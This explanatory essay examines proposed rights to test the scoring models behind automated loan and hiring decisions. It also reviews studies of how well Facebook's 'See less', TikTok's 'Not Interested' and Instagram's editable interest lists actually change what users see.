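With ordinary counterfactual explanations, the bank chooses which change to report. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes letting the person affected choose which changes to test. For 30 days after a refusal, that person could ask for access to a test version of the system. They could run up to 50 tests, entering altered details to see how the score changed, but would not see the model's internals. The organisation would have to use the same version of the model that made the decision.

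Stewart imagines a 58-year-old job applicant named Maria who scores 0.42 but needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. She then tries a different name and gets 0.58. The first change would have reversed the decision, so she could appeal and the employer would have to justify the difference. A large shift in her ranking could also be grounds for appeal, even if the outcome stayed the same. The employer might have a good answer, so a successful test wouldn't automatically reverse the decision.

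The loan applicant could find the bank's mistake with a single test, by entering her details as she knows them. If the score comes back as 0.83 instead of the 0.76 in her letter, the bank must have something wrong on file. The bank would have to give her an empty form, because if it had already filled in her income and hidden the figure, she could miss the error again.

Huang and Grote make a similar proposal. In one of their examples, a job applicant named Kenji would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. An employer that reports only the smallest change that would have led to his being hired could mention the experience and leave out his race. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the fact that he would have been hired if he were white, even if race was neither the smallest change nor the main reason for his rejection.

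Like Vredenburgh, they would also provide case workers, because people often don't know what to ask. Kyle Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but he may not have realised that this mattered to the personality test. Characteristics can also matter in combination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept a white man. Testing every combination takes three tests for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten, so someone has to choose which ones to try.

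Stewart analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions to show that access to evidence matters. In the 120 cases that had ended, complainants who had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without any succeeded in one of 11. Success included settlements of at least $50,000. Four complainants had received detailed explanations but no such evidence, and all four lost.

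Stewart warns that these numbers don't show cause and effect. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and complainants with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The coding adds to this problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted complainants as having some access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. Stewart also coded all the cases alone. The argument for testing rights is therefore mostly that it's unfair for a complaint to fail because the complainant couldn't get evidence.

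### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

One objection is that applicants would use the tests to find out what to lie about. This danger is greater with facts that nobody verifies than with income, because a bank can check the payslips of someone who learns that it wants an income of 2,700 and claims to earn that much. The danger is also greater for organisations that look for fraud, and Stewart would let only licensed representatives run tests on their systems. Huang and Grote add that people who already have advantages may be best placed to exploit what they learn, which could make inequality worse.

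A company could cheat too, by programming its test version to ignore age while its real system still counted it against applicants, much as carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections with unusual test cases, and penalties for treating tests differently from real applications.

Companies also worry that outsiders could copy a model by testing it repeatedly, and Huang and Grote add that the results might reveal sensitive information about other people. Both risks are reasons to limit the number of tests. Stewart thinks 50 is low enough to prevent copying, but this depends on the model. If a bank adds up points for 20 numerical facts, an applicant could work out the entire formula from 21 well-chosen tests. The limit therefore protects complicated models much better than the short, readable ones that some critics want banks to use.

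Fifty tests would still be enough for Maria to find out whether her age changed her own result, but not whether the employer discriminates in general. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated that detecting general discrimination could take as many as 2,555 pairs of cases.

All of this would cost money. A bank would have to store old versions of its model, answer applicants who submit new evidence and, if it reports disagreement between models, train many more models. Stewart expects few people to use the right, since only about 4 per cent of American consumers dispute their credit records each year. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an organisation that can't support challenges to a decision perhaps shouldn't automate it.

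### Why deleting film A changes nothing

Stewart wouldn't extend individual testing to recommendations and advertisements, because there are billions of them a day and their effects are usually minor and reversible. The public would get only aggregate information about them. That is reasonable when someone is recommended a dull film, but much less so when a teenager's feed keeps showing her weight-loss videos. Section 230, a law that shields platforms, would also be an obstacle for American users. The complainants in all six of Stewart's cases about platforms' liability lost because of it, even though they had examined the algorithm in full.

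In practice, most end users can only try to change what they see next. An explanation should help them do this, but it can also mislead them. Suppose the invented film service shows "Because you watched A" beside film Y. The user doesn't want Y, so she deletes A from her history. These are the scores as she goes on trying:

| What she does | Score of Y | Does Y appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | Yes |
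| Deletes A | 0.70 | Yes |
| Deletes B as well | 0.30 | No |
| Watches B again | 0.70 | Yes |

B still earns the full bonus after she deletes A, so she might reasonably conclude that the delete button is broken. Once she has found the right combination to delete, watching a single film undoes her work. Clicking "not interested" on Y might remove that film, but the bonus for space films would remain and could push up another one.

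### Asking Facebook for fewer ads

Facebook lets users mark an ad topic "See less" and promises that they "won't get as many ads about that topic". Castleman and Korolova tested this in early 2024 on two topics that can distress people, parenting and body weight. They assigned 110 of their 201 participants to parenting and 91 to body weight, and asked a randomly chosen half of each group to mark their topic "See less". The participants shared a few ads before the change, immediately after it and about a week later. The researchers rated each of the 3,868 ads as related, somewhat related or unrelated to the topic, counting "somewhat related" as half.

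| Average share of ads on the topic | Before | Immediately after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, no change | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

The share of body-weight advertisements tripled among people who had asked for fewer. This is partly because the researchers had told participants who saw no advertisements on their topic to visit the websites of companies such as WeightWatchers or Pampers. The researchers wanted to imitate people who keep browsing such sites, and they argue that the control should work for those people too.

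Castleman and Korolova conclude that "See less" is ineffective, because the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The table suggests a more cautious conclusion. From the first round to the last, the share of advertisements about parenting fell by 2.4 percentage points for people who used the control and rose by 6.1 for those who didn't. The share about body weight rose by 7.6 points with the control and 13.2 without it. Both comparisons favour the control, but only 74 people used it and nobody shared more than 22 advertisements, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, a user who still saw three times as many diet advertisements would be unlikely to feel that Facebook had kept its promise.

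The control may also work least well for the people who need it most. Among participants who marked parenting "See less", the share of parenting advertisements rose from 15.5 to 18.3 per cent for women aged 25 to 45, but fell from 18.7 to 4.1 per cent for everyone else. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the difference between the groups was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

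Facebook's explanations did little to help users find a better control. For 67 per cent of plainly local advertisements, the explanation contained only general facts such as the user's age, sex, language and country. Users can't change these, and none corresponds to a setting. After the change, most explanations of advertisements on the two topics were just as general. Castleman and Korolova suspect that AI targeting weakens "See less" as well as the explanations, because the advertiser may not have selected any interest for the control to block.

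### Telling TikTok you are not interested

TikTok's "Not Interested" button had a clearer effect. Kaplan and colleagues tested it on automated accounts. They could copy an account by replaying its viewing history to TikTok from another account, then treat accounts with the same history differently and compare the results.

The first experiment used accounts that had been watching cooking videos. For accounts that kept watching cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the next videos, compared with 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them. For accounts that marked them "Not Interested", the share was 4.75 per cent, which wasn't significantly different from the share for an account that had never shown an interest in cooking.

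The researchers then ran five experiments on each of three topics. Each account rejected a topic for 200 videos, by skipping or with the button. Some accounts then started watching the topic again. The researchers recorded a relapse if one of these accounts got significantly more videos on the topic than an account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Button worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
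|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues regard the relapses as a failure of user control. One could argue the opposite for cooking, since an account that plays every cooking video to the end gives TikTok a good reason to show more. That argument is much weaker for someone trying to stop gambling, who might watch a betting video in a weak moment but pressed the button because she didn't want such moments to determine her feed.

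Real people are also less consistent than these accounts, which rejected every video they identified as on-topic and did nothing else. TikTok hides the button in the share menu or behind a long press, so many users may never find it. According to Northeastern Global News (2026), Kaplan still advises people to use it because it generally works better than swiping past a video. Another of the researchers, Piotr Sapiezynski, hopes regulators will examine whether the button's unreliability breaks European consumer law. TikTok hadn't replied to the outlet's request for comment when the article appeared.

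### Topic lists that users can edit

The newest controls show users the interests a service has inferred about them and let them correct mistakes. Instagram launched one called Your Algorithm in December 2025 for its short videos in the United States, and by June 2026 it covered the whole app worldwide, in English. Users can correct the AI-written summary of their interests by adding a topic or typing what they want to see more or less of. They can also tap a label on a post, such as "From Running", to change that preference. Tubefilter (2025) reports that X and YouTube had introduced similar tools earlier. TikTok has tested a control in its "Manage Topics" tool for the amount of AI-generated content users see, according to ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content*.

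Such a list has an advantage over a button on each video because it shows the user something like the recorded income in the loan case. A woman whose brother watched space films on her account would see "space" on her list and know it was wrong. Removing a whole topic could also solve the problem with film A, since the service could stop counting both A and B.

Whether the edit works depends on how the service uses it. If removing "space" cancels the 0.40 bonus in the invented recommender, Y falls to 0.30 and disappears. If the service instead treats the edit as one more signal and subtracts 0.10, Y falls to 0.60 and stays. The user would see the same edited list in both cases. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, several models select Instagram's suggested posts, so a short list of topics is unlikely to include everything that affects the selection.

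*Improving social media for democratic discourse*, a proposal from October 2026, describes a feed that keeps a log of every instruction the user has typed. Users could change old instructions later, or turn each one up or down if it had changed the feed too little or too much. They would still have to judge the effect of each edit by watching their feed.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Your Algorithm. Official audits under the EU's Digital Services Act haven't provided this kind of test either. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the audit reports on Facebook and Instagram. EY's auditors confirmed that users could easily find and change their recommendation settings, but the two reports were nearly identical and neither covered how people experience the controls.

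Researchers could adapt the method Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok. They would create pairs of Instagram accounts with the same history, remove "running" from one account's list in each pair, and count the running posts each account received over the following weeks. They could also check whether the posts disappeared or merely lost their "From Running" labels. They would have to repeat the test regularly, because Meta says its models and the signals they use change frequently.
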